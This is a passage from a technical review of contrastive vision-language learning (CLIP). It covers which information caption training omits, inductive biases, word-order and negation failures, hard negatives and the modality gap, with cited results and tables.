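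Captions still contribute indirectly. To build a labelled data set, people must agree on a list of classes and apply it consistently to every image, which favours small and uniform collections. Images from the web already come with text, so CLIP's developers could train on photographs, sketches, paintings and logos together without having them labelled. Fang and colleagues think language's real contribution to robustness is that it makes a varied training set easy to assemble.

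## What information does training on pairs leave out?

Suppose captions of bird photographs never mention the weather, and the weather is unrelated to which bird is in the picture. Then CLIP can't lower its loss by encoding whether it is raining, because the density ratio determines the best possible scores and the weather doesn't affect that ratio.

A photograph's ratios depend only on what it shows about the things that influence captions, such as the species. If two photographs show the bird equally clearly and differ only in the weather, they have the same ratio with every caption, so they also have the same best scores. More data can't change this, because the ratios are already those for unlimited data.

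The prediction depends on both conditions. Suppose no caption mentions rain, but it is raining in 60% of heron photographs and 30% of swan photographs. If a grey blur is equally likely to be either bird, rain raises the probability that it is a heron to two thirds. The best scores then depend on rain, because rain helps predict whether the caption contains the word "heron".

### No reason to encode is not a reason to erase

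An embedding can contain information about the weather even if the loss doesn't reward it. Suppose the caption embeddings occupy only 300 of 512 dimensions. Image embeddings can then encode the weather in the other 212 without changing any score. The loss also constrains only the final embedding, and earlier layers may contain much more information. If the weather is correlated with something that captions mention, the embedding also helps to predict the weather through that correlation.

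Theory doesn't settle how much private information survives training. In *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in this field, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that InfoNCE does not guarantee that private information is removed. But they also describe a proof by Gui and colleagues that, in an ideal case, if training also adjusts the temperature, the best encoders use only as many dimensions as the shared information requires, leaving none for private information.

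In practice, some private information survives. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, generated pairs of observations from three random vectors. One vector influenced both observations, and each of the others influenced only one. After ordinary contrastive training, each embedding contained about 12 bits of information about the shared vector and about 4 bits about its own private vector. Each embedding was also estimated to contain almost 0.2 bits about the other observation's private vector. The true value must be zero, because that vector had no influence on the embedding's own observation, so the error in the estimates is probably much smaller than 4 bits.

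### Captions that omit or misstate things

Cai and colleagues prove the omission prediction for a model in which an image reflects a set of properties, such as shape, size and colour. Captions always omit some of these properties and sometimes misstate others. For example, captions might never mention an animal's size and sometimes give the wrong colour, so that a large black cat is described as "a red cat". Only the shape is then always given correctly.

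The theorem concerns encoders with exactly as many outputs as there are properties that captions always state correctly. If such encoders minimize the alignment-entropy objective, their outputs depend only on those properties. (Recovery is only local, and the objective is not quite InfoNCE.)

The theorem by Daunhawer and colleagues already covered private factors but assumed they were independent of everything else. Here the omitted properties may depend on the mentioned ones in any way. The embedding can then help predict the omitted properties, but no better than the mentioned properties do.

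The theorem assumes that captions either always omit a property or never do, whereas real captions mention a property some of the time. If a property is mentioned occasionally, encoding it lowers the InfoNCE loss, but only slightly. Suppose that a property has two equally likely values and is unrelated to everything else. If 1% of captions state its value and the rest reveal nothing about it, encoding the property lowers the loss by at most about 0.007, compared with a loss of 10.4 for random guessing at CLIP's batch size.

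Cai and colleagues tested the theorem in three settings where they controlled the captions:

- **Simulated data.** Ten properties influenced the images, and the number that also influenced the simulated captions ranged from one to ten. When the properties were independent, the embeddings predicted the included ones almost perfectly ($R^2$ near 1) and the omitted ones hardly at all ($R^2$ near 0). When the properties were correlated, the embeddings also partly predicted some of the omitted ones.
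- **MPI3D-Complex.** These are real images with seven independent factors. The captions described between one and five of them. In other runs, the captions covered all five but replaced some of the values at random 90% of the time. The embeddings predicted the reliably stated factors well and the others poorly, even though all the factors were discrete, which the theorem doesn't allow.
- **Causal3DIdent.** In these rendered scenes, some properties influence others. When captions gave only the object's shape, only the shape was predictable from the image embedding. When captions also gave the object's position, its colour became partly predictable, although no caption mentioned it, because colour depended on position.

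These experiments are good evidence for the prediction because the researchers controlled which properties the captions reliably described. However, the simulation changed the embedding size along with the captions, so the encoders always had exactly as many outputs as there were reliable properties. Unlike CLIP's loss, the loss in all three settings also pushed images away from other images.

### How often captions mention things

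To study a real model, Cai and colleagues chose two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on the web collection LAION-400M. They listed 146 visual concepts in 15 groups and counted how often each concept or a synonym appeared in the training captions. On average, a colour appeared in 2.16% of captions, an object in 1.63%, a post-processing effect in 0.0118%, and a stereotype in 0.0003%.

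They then collected up to 200 Flickr photographs per concept and had the models choose among the concepts in each group. Both models did better on frequently mentioned groups, such as animals and objects, than on rarely mentioned ones, such as emotions and character traits.

This pattern fits the prediction, but it can't show that omissions from captions are the cause. A concept may be rare in captions because it is rare in pictures, not because captions leave it out, and the counts can't separate these explanations. Some groups of concepts are also harder to judge from a picture. A photograph may show clearly that an animal is a dog, but it can't show whether a person is trustworthy. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the prompts may matter too. A better test would be to train two models on the same images, with mentions of a concept deleted from one model's captions.

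### When leaving something out helps

Leaving out a property can help when that property is unreliable in new settings. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows will fail on photos of cows on a beach. If captions never mention the background, training rewards the encoder less for representing it, and a classifier trained on the embeddings is less able to rely on it.

Cai and colleagues prove that if captions omit or misstate exactly the properties that change between training and use, the best encoders depend only on the stable ones. In their simulation, they changed the distribution of two of the ten properties after training. Classification on the changed data was more accurate when a suitable choice of properties had been omitted or misstated. On unchanged data, captions that covered more properties gave better predictions.

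They also point to earlier work that fine-tuned CLIP on captions deliberately altered so that stylistic details no longer matched the images. The resulting features were more robust, even against images designed to fool the model. This strategy requires knowing in advance which properties later tasks won't need, which may be possible for a cow detector but not for a general-purpose encoder.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

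Whether an omission does harm depends on the task. The redundancy assumption, which Tosh and colleagues stated in terms of prediction errors, describes tasks for which it does little. In terms of mutual information, the photograph $x$ and caption $t$ are redundant for a target $y$ if, for some small $\varepsilon$,

$$I(x;y\mid t)\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(t;y\mid x)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $I(x;y\mid t)$ is the information that the photograph adds about the target once the caption is known.

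Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, describes what happens when the assumption fails. It splits the information that the photograph and caption together provide about the target into four parts:

$$I(x,t;y)=R+U_x+U_t+S, \qquad I(x;y)=R+U_x, \qquad I(t;y)=R+U_t$$

Redundant information, $R$, is available from either source. Unique information, $U_x$ or $U_t$, is available from only one. Synergistic information, $S$, is available only from the two together. Each kind has a simple example with a target worth one bit:

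| Target | Photograph alone | Caption alone | Both | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron or swan, which both sources reveal | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Rain or sunshine, which only the photograph shows | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |
| Whether the caption is sarcastic | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

In the third example, the photograph shows rain or sunshine, the caption is "Lovely weather" or "Awful weather", and all four combinations are equally common. The caption is sarcastic when it contradicts the photograph.

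Subtracting the equations gives $I(x;y\mid t)=U_x+S$. The redundancy assumption therefore requires both unique and synergistic information to be small.

In the sarcasm example, the photographs and captions are independent, so every density ratio is 1 and the encoders learn nothing from these pairs. But a CLIP model trained on sincere captions would learn to represent the weather in both photographs and captions, so a low similarity between the two would reveal the sarcasm. Contrastive training misses information that is synergistic in its own training pairs, but the features it learns can still help with a synergistic task on other data.

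### What the loss of unique information costs

Liang and colleagues calculate how much task information remains if the embeddings $z_x$ and $z_t$ keep everything that the two sources share and nothing else about the target:

$$I(z_x,z_t;y)=I(x,t;y)-I(x;y\mid t)-I(t;y\mid x)$$

If a task needs one bit that both the photograph and its caption contain and one bit that only the photograph contains, the embeddings keep only the shared bit. The more a task depends on information found in only one source, the more of the information it needs is missing from the embeddings.

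This calculates how much would be lost if training erased private information, but doesn't prove that training erases it. The 4 bits that survived in the paper's experiment suggest that real encoders lose less. The formula also can't hold when synergy is large. In the sarcasm example it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit, and information can't be negative.

Their remedy, FactorCL, trains separate embeddings for shared and private information. In the experiment with random vectors, its private embeddings contained more than 7 bits of information about the private vectors, and its shared embeddings still contained about 10 bits about the shared vector. But FactorCL isn't designed to capture synergy.

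*What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoMM, a method that addresses all three kinds of information. CoMM uses one network to combine both sources into a single embedding for the pair. Training makes two altered copies of the whole pair, pulls their embeddings together, and pushes the embeddings of other pairs away. Any information that survives the alterations can help match the copies, whether it comes from one source or both. Further loss terms match the embedding of each source alone with that of the full pair.

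The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on four data sets. The tasks are detecting sentiment in videos (MOSI), humour in talks (UR-FUNNY) and sarcasm in television programmes (MUStARD), and making predictions from hospital records (MIMIC).

| Training method | MOSI | UR-FUNNY | MUStARD | MIMIC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between sources only | 47.8% | 50.1% | 53.5% | 66.7% | 54.5% |
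| Contrast between and within sources | 49.0% | 59.9% | 53.9% | 65.5% | 57.1% |
| FactorCL | 51.2% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| CoMM | 67.5% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.4% | 65.2% |

CoMM did much better on the three video tasks, where tone of voice or facial expression can change the meaning of the words. It made no real difference on the hospital records.

Predicting a film's genre from its poster and plot summary gives a more direct comparison with CLIP. With OpenAI's original CLIP weights, a linear classifier on both embeddings scored 58.9% on F1, which combines precision and recall. After further contrastive training on posters and plots, the score fell to 54.5%. CoMM, starting from CLIP's weights, reached 61.5%. We would expect the score to fall after further contrastive training if that training discarded details that only the poster or only the plot contains, but training on a much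 smaller collection could also have damaged the features in other ways.

Dufumier and colleagues also tested each kind of information separately, on pairs of artificial images with the same shape but different textures. Contrastive learning between the images captured the shape but not the textures. CoMM's embedding predicted the shape with 99.9% accuracy and the textures with 87.8%, compared with 10% for guessing.

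The test for synergy used training pairs in which the texture of one image always determined the colour of the other, then measured whether a linear classifier could tell which new pairs followed the rule. The classifier was right 71.9% of the time with CoMM's embeddings, but did no better than the 50% expected from guessing with embeddings trained by contrasting the two images. This test may be unfair to methods that embed each image separately. Their loss does reward encoding both the texture and the colour, because one predicts the other in the training pairs. But even if the two embeddings encode them perfectly, a linear classifier can't check whether they match, because it can only add up evidence from each embedding.

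CoMM's score of 71.9% also leaves room for improvement. Yarici and AlRegib (2026) argue in *SynCo* that networks learn synergy slowly because it requires combining the sources. Their method uses a linear formula to predict the joint embedding from the embeddings of the separate sources, and applies an extra contrastive loss to whatever the formula fails to predict. They report a 5.98% gain on the synergy test.

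These methods have drawbacks. CoMM's theory assumes that the altered copies share exactly the information the later task needs, which nobody can ensure when that task is unknown. A joint embedding is also less convenient for search. CLIP can embed millions of photographs in advance and compare a new caption with all of them, but a network that combines both sources has to process the new caption together with each photograph.

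Alignment does not harm every task, either. In *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025) prove that aligning two sources can force linear encoders to lose information that only one source contains. They observed the same loss with nonlinear networks on artificial images. But when they aligned radar and optical satellite images of forests, the accuracy of tree-species predictions on the training data did not fall. They suspect that the radar images contained nothing useful that the optical ones lacked.

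### Keeping a separate private part

*Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAnchor, which keeps CLIP's separate encoders and adds small networks that turn each CLIP embedding into a shared vector and a private vector. A contrastive loss pulls the shared vectors of a pair towards their average. Another network reconstructs the original embedding from that average and the private vector, which trains the private vector to hold what the average lacks.

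One test used greyscale images of simple objects with captions that gave their shape, texture and colour, so only the captions contained the colour. Shape and texture were almost perfectly predictable from FAnchor's shared vectors when these had more than eight dimensions, and colour was perfectly predictable from the captions' private vectors. Keeping shared information out of the private vectors was harder. With 64 dimensions, texture could be predicted from the private vectors of every competing method with over 90% accuracy, compared with at most 46% for FAnchor and 10% for guessing. More shared information generally leaked into the private vectors as the number of dimensions grew, which is consistent with the argument about spare capacity.

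Real data doesn't divide neatly into shared and private information. In one video clip, human annotators marked "wind noise" as only audible and "wind rustling leaves" as only visible, even though the moving leaves are evidence of the noise. On such clips, every method Vo and colleagues tested could keep more private information only by letting more shared information into the private part of the representation.

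The shared part was also less likely to match an image to an altered caption. When the search collection included captions with one word changed, FAnchor ranked an altered caption first for 7 to 11% of images, compared with 23 to 30% for CLIP with a fine-tuned final layer. But on the ordinary collection, FAnchor ranked a correct caption first for only 50.7% of images, while the fine-tuned CLIP did so for 58.6%.

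FAnchor leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, so it can preserve only information that is already in CLIP's embeddings. If the encoders have discarded information about the weather, the private vector can't restore it.

### Images that CLIP can't tell apart

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues looked for details that CLIP misses. They searched two large image collections for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's embedding but below 0.6 in the embedding of DINOv2, an image-only model. Many of the differences were obvious to people, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of questions about such details correctly.

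They used these pairs to build a test called MMVP-VLM, which has 135 image pairs in nine categories. Each image has a short description, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. A model that embeds both images almost identically can do worse, because the same description then tends to score higher for both.

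The table includes SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025. Its scores come from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *VITRIX-CLIPIN*.

| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | All pairs | Orientation | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 75.5% | 19.3% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| MetaCLIP (ViT-H/14) | 80.6% | 25.2% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| EVA-02 (5 billion parameters) | 82.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
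| SigLIP (SO/14) | 82.0% | 37.8% | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| DFN (ViT-H/14) | 83.4% | 39.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (SO/14) | 83.2% | 35.6% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

Newer models do better than the original CLIP, but SigLIP 2 still fails on almost two thirds of the pairs. Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose the pairs. They selected images that the original CLIP embedded alike, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

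Tong and colleagues found that larger models and more data clearly helped in only two of the nine categories, colour and the state of an object. This fits the omission prediction, since captions probably include colours much more often than the direction a dog is facing. But the evidence is weak, because each category has only 15 pairs and a single pair changes the score by 6.67 points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) advises against interpreting the category scores individually. The models may also fail on details that were included in their training captions.

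CLIP may still encode the difference between two images whose embeddings are highly similar, since a cosine of 0.95 leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between them. But other networks seem to have trouble using that difference. Chatbots built on CLIP's image encoder tended to fail in the same categories as CLIP. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features into one of these chatbots, it got better at visual details but worse at following instructions.

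If omission is the problem, more complete captions should help. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained CLIP further on machine-written captions of about 300 tokens. They also used pairs of images that differed by one edit, with each image's caption serving as a negative for the other, so that the encoder could lower the loss by representing the edit. By their measurement, the score of OpenAI's model rose from 18.5% to 30.4%. With the same method, SigLIP 2's score rose only from 35.6% to 36.3%, a difference of one test pair.

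Other methods get the missing details from the images themselves. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) adjusts CLIP's embeddings to align more closely with DINOv2's, which raised the scores of three CLIP models by 2 to 3 points. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) trains the encoder to help an image generator reconstruct the picture, which rewards the encoder for keeping details whether or not a caption mentions them. The reported gains are larger, at 14.1% for OpenAI's CLIP and 8.9% for a MetaCLIP model.

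## Does the loss alone determine what a network learns?

The theorems so far describe encoders that minimize the loss on unlimited data. In a real collection, most captions occur only once, and the loss then leaves much of the embedding undetermined. Suppose the heron photograph and its caption swap embeddings with a bicycle photograph and its caption. Each photograph still matches its own caption, so the training loss over the whole collection doesn't change, even though the heron photograph's embedding is now among those of bicycles.

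Trained networks can't easily treat each image-caption pair separately. A text encoder tends to give similar vectors to captions that share the word "heron", and an image encoder does the same for photographs with similar shapes and textures. If the text encoder treated every caption as an arbitrary string, it couldn't use the words that captions share. Part of the explanation for CLIP's features must therefore lie in the networks themselves.

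### Equal loss, unequal features

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a perfect encoder and a useless one have the same loss. Each input is a list of numbers, all +1 or −1, and the first few determine its class. A pair consists of two altered copies of one input. The alteration keeps the first few numbers and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0 and 1, so it changes only the numbers that don't affect the class.

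But shrinking a number doesn't change its sign, so an encoder can still work out the entire input from either copy. It can then give each input an arbitrary place in the embedding space. This satisfies the loss, because the two copies land together and different inputs land apart, even though an input's place is unrelated to its class.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
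|---|---|---|
| Minimizer that separates the classes | 4.939 | 100% |
| Minimizer that ignores the classes | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one has the highest loss and the best features. It can't compute signs, so it can't produce the arbitrary arrangement. Weight decay raised the neural network's accuracy by 15 percentage points while the loss hardly changed.

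Saunshi and colleagues prove that the problem is general when no two inputs can produce the same altered copy. We can take any encoder, shuffle which input gets which embedding, and obtain another encoder with an equal or lower loss. If there are many more inputs than embedding dimensions, some shuffle leaves a linear classifier little better than chance. A guarantee that depends only on the pairs and the value of the loss must also hold for this shuffled encoder, so it can't rule out near-chance accuracy. The graph bound by HaoChen, Wei and colleagues is one such guarantee. Without overlap, its graph splits into a separate component for each photograph, so $\rho$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

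Overlap seems to be rare in practice. In one test, a network was trained to recognize which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This doesn't refute the graph bound's assumption, because the bound concerns all possible photographs, and near-duplicates are more common among those than among 5,000. But training uses only the images in the collection.

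They also removed the overlap deliberately, by adding a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each image. A vision transformer then reached a much lower loss than a convolutional network (ResNet-18), but its features classified images little better than chance. The convolutional network ignored the extra pixels, and its features remained good. Both losses were measured on unseen images, so overfitting does not explain the result.

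An experiment with news articles gave a similar result. Each pair was two copies of the same article, each missing a random 30% of its words. The simplest encoder averaged one vector per word and ignored word order. A linear classifier on its embeddings identified the article's topic, out of four, about 90% of the time. A transformer achieved a lower contrastive loss, but a linear classifier on its embeddings failed to identify the topic.

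Restricting the encoder can also provide guarantees that a fully flexible encoder lacks. For a version of the first example, Saunshi and colleagues prove that a linear encoder classifies well if its loss is close to the lowest any linear encoder can reach. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This helps explain how a few hundred dimensions can be enough for data with far more clusters.

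### When pairs vary only some factors

The network's architecture also affects the recovery of continuous factors. Zimmermann's theorem recovers the direction in which a bird faces, up to rotation, if every direction has some chance of appearing in the second photograph. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, turn this requirement into what they call the diversity condition. Let $z$ stand for the hidden factors of one observation and $\tilde z$ for those of its partner. For almost every $z$ and every set of values $A$,

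$$P(z\in A)>0 \quad\text{implies}\quad P(\tilde z\in A\mid z)>0$$

Any factor values that occur in the data must also be possible in each item's partner. This condition fails if pairs always agree on some factor. If every heron photograph is paired with a heron, for example, swans occur in the data but never as partners of herons.

To see what goes wrong, split the factors into a part $u$ that never changes within a pair and a part $v$ that does, and let $(u,v)$ be a point on a sphere. A faithful encoder reproduces this point, up to rotation. A distorted one shrinks the second part slightly and rescales the result to length 1:

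$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\|(u,\lambda v)\|}, \qquad \lambda<1$$

Suppose $u=0.6$ in both members of a pair, while $v$ is $(0.8, 0)$ in one and $(0, 0.8)$ in the other. The faithful embeddings have a dot product of 0.36. With $\lambda=0.9$, it rises to 0.41 because the embeddings give less weight to $v$, which differs within the pair. The higher dot product lowers the loss, but the distortion also spreads the embeddings less evenly, which raises it. For a small distortion, the decrease is proportional to $1-\lambda$ and the increase to $(1-\lambda)^2$, so the decrease is larger. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that some distorted encoder of this kind therefore has a lower loss than every faithful one, even with unlimited negatives.

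This agrees with the theorems in which encoders drop style factors, since shrinking $v$ is a step towards dropping it. The new result also shows that a more flexible network can't solve the problem, because the faithful solution doesn't have the lowest loss.

The experiment to test this used points from a sphere in three dimensions and five processes for turning the points into observations. The score is the linear $R^2$ between the embeddings and the true points. In the last three columns, both points in each pair had the same first coordinate.

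| Generating process | All factors vary | One fixed, generic network | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (the point itself) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible neural network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Patches (piecewise rotations) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

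With a generic network, recovery fell to between 0.05 and 0.13 on three of the processes. The most striking was the identity process, where the network only had to copy its input, but training led it away from that solution. The spiral was an exception, but recovery there varied widely between runs.

An embedding with a low linear $R^2$ may still encode the fixed coordinate nonlinearly, as recovery by block allows.

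The matched encoders had a structure designed to invert the generating process, and they recovered the points almost perfectly in three of the four cases. The exception was the invertible neural network, which has no simple inverse to build into an encoder. This shows that the right architecture can make up for what the pairs lack. But the experimenters could design these encoders because they knew the generating process, and nobody knows the one that turns a scene into a photograph.

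A test on CIFAR-10 used more realistic architectures: a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters. The convolutional network always did best and the fully connected one always worst. That ranking is weak evidence, since convolutional networks are good at classifying small images however they are trained. Better evidence comes from leaving out random cropping, which made the pairs less varied and widened the gap between the best and worst networks.

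The corrected loss in the table draws its negatives only from points that share the fixed coordinate. Since that coordinate no longer helps to identify the partner, the encoder has to use the other coordinates. Faithful encoders then minimize the loss, but so do other encoders, and recovery improved only to about 0.6.

### Why word order hardly matters to the loss

The choice of negatives matters for captions too. If a photograph shows a horse eating grass, hardly any of the thousands of other captions in a random batch will mention both a horse and grass, so an encoder can find the right caption from its words while ignoring their order. Such an encoder would also give a high score to "the grass is eating the horse", but the loss doesn't penalize this because that caption isn't in the batch.

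The density ratio doesn't fully determine what the network learns either. The loss depends only on the scores of captions that occur in the data. If nobody writes "the grass is eating the horse", the encoder can give that sentence any embedding without affecting the loss, even with unlimited data.

Other captions do occur in both orders, such as "a dog behind a tree" and "a tree behind a dog", and their ideal scores differ. But learning the difference lowers the loss only slightly, as with herons and egrets, because a caption and its reversed version rarely appear in the same batch.

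Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, measured how much CLIP relies on word order. They shuffled all the words in the captions of COCO's 5,000 test images and had the model find the right caption for each image. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the images with the original captions and for 34.1% with the shuffled ones. The researchers call such losses marginal, which understates a drop of a third, but CLIP still succeeded on about two thirds as many images without any word order. They also cite an earlier study in which training on unordered words instead of captions did little harm to zero-shot classification.

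The ARO benchmark tests sensitivity to word order. In the relation test, the model chooses between a true description of an image, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the same description with the objects swapped, "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test swaps adjectives, so that a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP was right about 60% of the time on each test, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to choose between an original caption and four scrambled versions, it was right 46% of the time on COCO captions and 59% on Flickr30k captions, compared with 20% for guessing.

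### Harder negatives

If random negatives don't reward attention to word order, training with harder negatives should. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding similar images to each batch and a negative for each caption, made by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives or other parts. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored about 80% on relations, 71% on attributes, 86% on COCO word order and 91% on Flickr30k word order. Its performance on ordinary image classification and retrieval hardly dropped.

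These gains may overstate how much the model learned about images. A model can solve many of the tests from the text alone, because the wrong captions describe implausible things, such as an open cat or grass eating. The artificial negatives also never appear as correct captions during training, so a model can lower its loss by learning to reject odd sentences without comparing them with the image.

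The scores for individual relations support this suspicion. The middle column is for a model with the same further training but no added negatives.

| Relation | CLIP | Further training only | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| sitting on | 58% | 78% | 97% |
| in front of | 54% | 70% | 75% |
| behind | 56% | 34% | 29% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% | 50% |

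NegCLIP is almost perfect when the swapped caption is absurd, as in "the shirt is wearing the man". It is no better than guessing on left and right, where both captions are plausible and only the picture shows which is right. Left and right make up almost two thirds of the test cases, but the overall score of 80% counts every relation equally. The scores for "in front of" and "behind" changed in opposite directions, which also suggests that the model favors certain wordings. A model that scored captions higher when they named the main object first would be right about "the man is in front of the tree" and wrong about "the tree is behind the man".

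The theory of the loss leads to the same concern. If negatives come from a distribution $q(t)$ instead of the ordinary distribution of captions, the derivation of the best possible score gives

$$S^*(x,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{q(t)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

A scrambled sentence that is common among the negatives but never accompanies a photograph has a ratio of zero for every photograph, so the model minimizes the loss by giving it the lowest possible score with all of them.

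Negatives can also be too similar to the true caption. Rusak and colleagues extended their theorem to negatives that resemble the observation. The ideal score weights each factor by $\Lambda_i^+-\Lambda_i^-$, where $\Lambda_i^+$ measures how closely true partners agree on the factor and $\Lambda_i^-$ measures how closely negatives do. If every negative contained the same nouns as the true caption, the nouns would no longer help to identify it, so representing them would not help to lower the loss. Mixing these hard negatives with random ones avoids this problem. In their simulations, further training on such a mixture improved recovery of the factors.

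### Negation

CLIP has similar trouble with "no", "not" and "without". *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) compares models on two tests. In CC-Neg, the model sees an image and chooses between its caption and a copy that wrongly says something in the picture is absent. In NegRefCOCOg, the model chooses the image that matches a caption saying something is absent. CoN-CLIP and NegationCLIP are earlier attempts to teach CLIP negation. All the models have the same architecture.

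| Model | CC-Neg (the negated caption is wrong) | NegRefCOCOg (the negated caption is right) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.7% | 57.7% |
| CoN-CLIP | 99.7% | 55.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| Omni-NegCLIP | 99.6% | 64.6% |

CoN-CLIP's training pushes images away from negated captions. This made it nearly perfect on the first test, CC-Neg (99.7%), but slightly worse than the original CLIP on the second. A model could get a perfect score on CC-Neg by rejecting every caption that contains a negation, so CoN-CLIP's score is poor evidence that it understands negation.

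Omni-NegCLIP's loss also pulls true negated captions towards their images. The model does better than CLIP on both tests, but its score of 64.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Xu found that removing this pull from the loss lowered the score to 54.8%. Negated captions therefore have to appear as correct answers too, as the formula for $S^*$ would suggest.

### Can theory explain these failures?

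In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem on shared factors to captions made of separate words. They prove that two kinds of text encoder minimize the loss and align perfectly with the images, but only one of them can distinguish a caption from versions with swapped, replaced or added words. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoder captures how the words fit together.

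The theorem shows that a blind encoder can be optimal, but not that training produces one. It also uses the alignment-entropy objective and treats words as continuous vectors. The experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues fill part of this gap by showing that trained models largely ignore word order. The cause probably involves the text encoder as well as the negatives. A transformer receives the position of every word, so it could use word order, but doing so would reduce the loss only slightly on ordinary batches, and identifying the words may be easier to learn.

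### The gap between images and captions

Another prediction of the alignment-entropy theorems fails for trained models. At the minimum of that objective, a photograph and its caption have the same embedding, so images and captions must occupy the same region. In CLIP, the two regions are completely separate. *Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) described this modality gap, which is often measured as the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding.

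The gap doesn't conflict with the result on density ratios. That result fixes the scores only up to a constant, and a constant is enough to separate the two groups. Take any pair of encoders $f$ and $g$ with embeddings of length 1, and give each embedding one extra coordinate:

$$f'(x)=\bigl(\sqrt{1-c^2}\,f(x),\ c\bigr), \qquad g'(t)=\bigl(\sqrt{1-c^2}\,g(t),\ -c\bigr)$$

The new embeddings still have length 1, and their dot product is

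$$f'(x)\cdot g'(t)=(1-c^2)\,f(x)\cdot g(t)-c^2$$

The $-c^2$ term is the same for every caption, so it cancels in the InfoNCE fraction. Multiplying the temperature by $1-c^2$ cancels the scaling of the similarities by the same factor. The loss is therefore the same for any gap, as long as the embedding has a spare dimension and training can adjust the temperature.

With $c=0.7$, the similarity between a photograph and a perfectly matching caption falls from 1 to 0.02, and the similarity to an unrelated caption falls from 0 to −0.49. The matching caption still scores higher, so zero-shot classification gives the same answers. But two unrelated captions now have a similarity of 0.49, so in a search through a mixed collection of images and texts, a caption would match unrelated captions better than the photograph it describes.

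Since the loss permits a gap of any size, something else must determine its size in a trained model. *Mind the Gap* proposes that the gap begins at initialization, because a deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different weights produce two different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the separation.

Later experiments show that this explanation is incomplete. Schrodi and colleagues found in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) that a gap emerged even when training started without one. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation without the previously proposed causes, in which a gap still remained at the end of training. The paper concludes that contrastive training itself produces the gap, even with only one kind of data.

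Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the gap to unequal information in images and captions. A photograph contains many details that its caption leaves out, so the encoders can't align the two perfectly. They also found that only a few embedding dimensions drive the gap, much as in the example with one extra coordinate, and that the contrastive loss can sometimes narrow it.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, look for the cause in the form of the symmetric loss. Let $p_f$ and $p_g$ be the distributions of the image and caption embeddings. For large batches and a low temperature, the loss is approximately

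$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\cdot g(t)\bigr]-\frac{H(p_f)+H(p_g)}{2}-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_f\,\|\,p_g)+\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_f)}{2}$$

plus a constant. The first term rewards alignment and the second rewards spreading out, as in the alignment-entropy objective. The third is missing from that objective, and it rewards a difference between the two distributions. It arises because the negatives for an image are captions. The loss pushes images away from regions crowded with captions, and captions away from regions crowded with images. When one encoder produces both members of a pair, the two distributions are the same and this term disappears.

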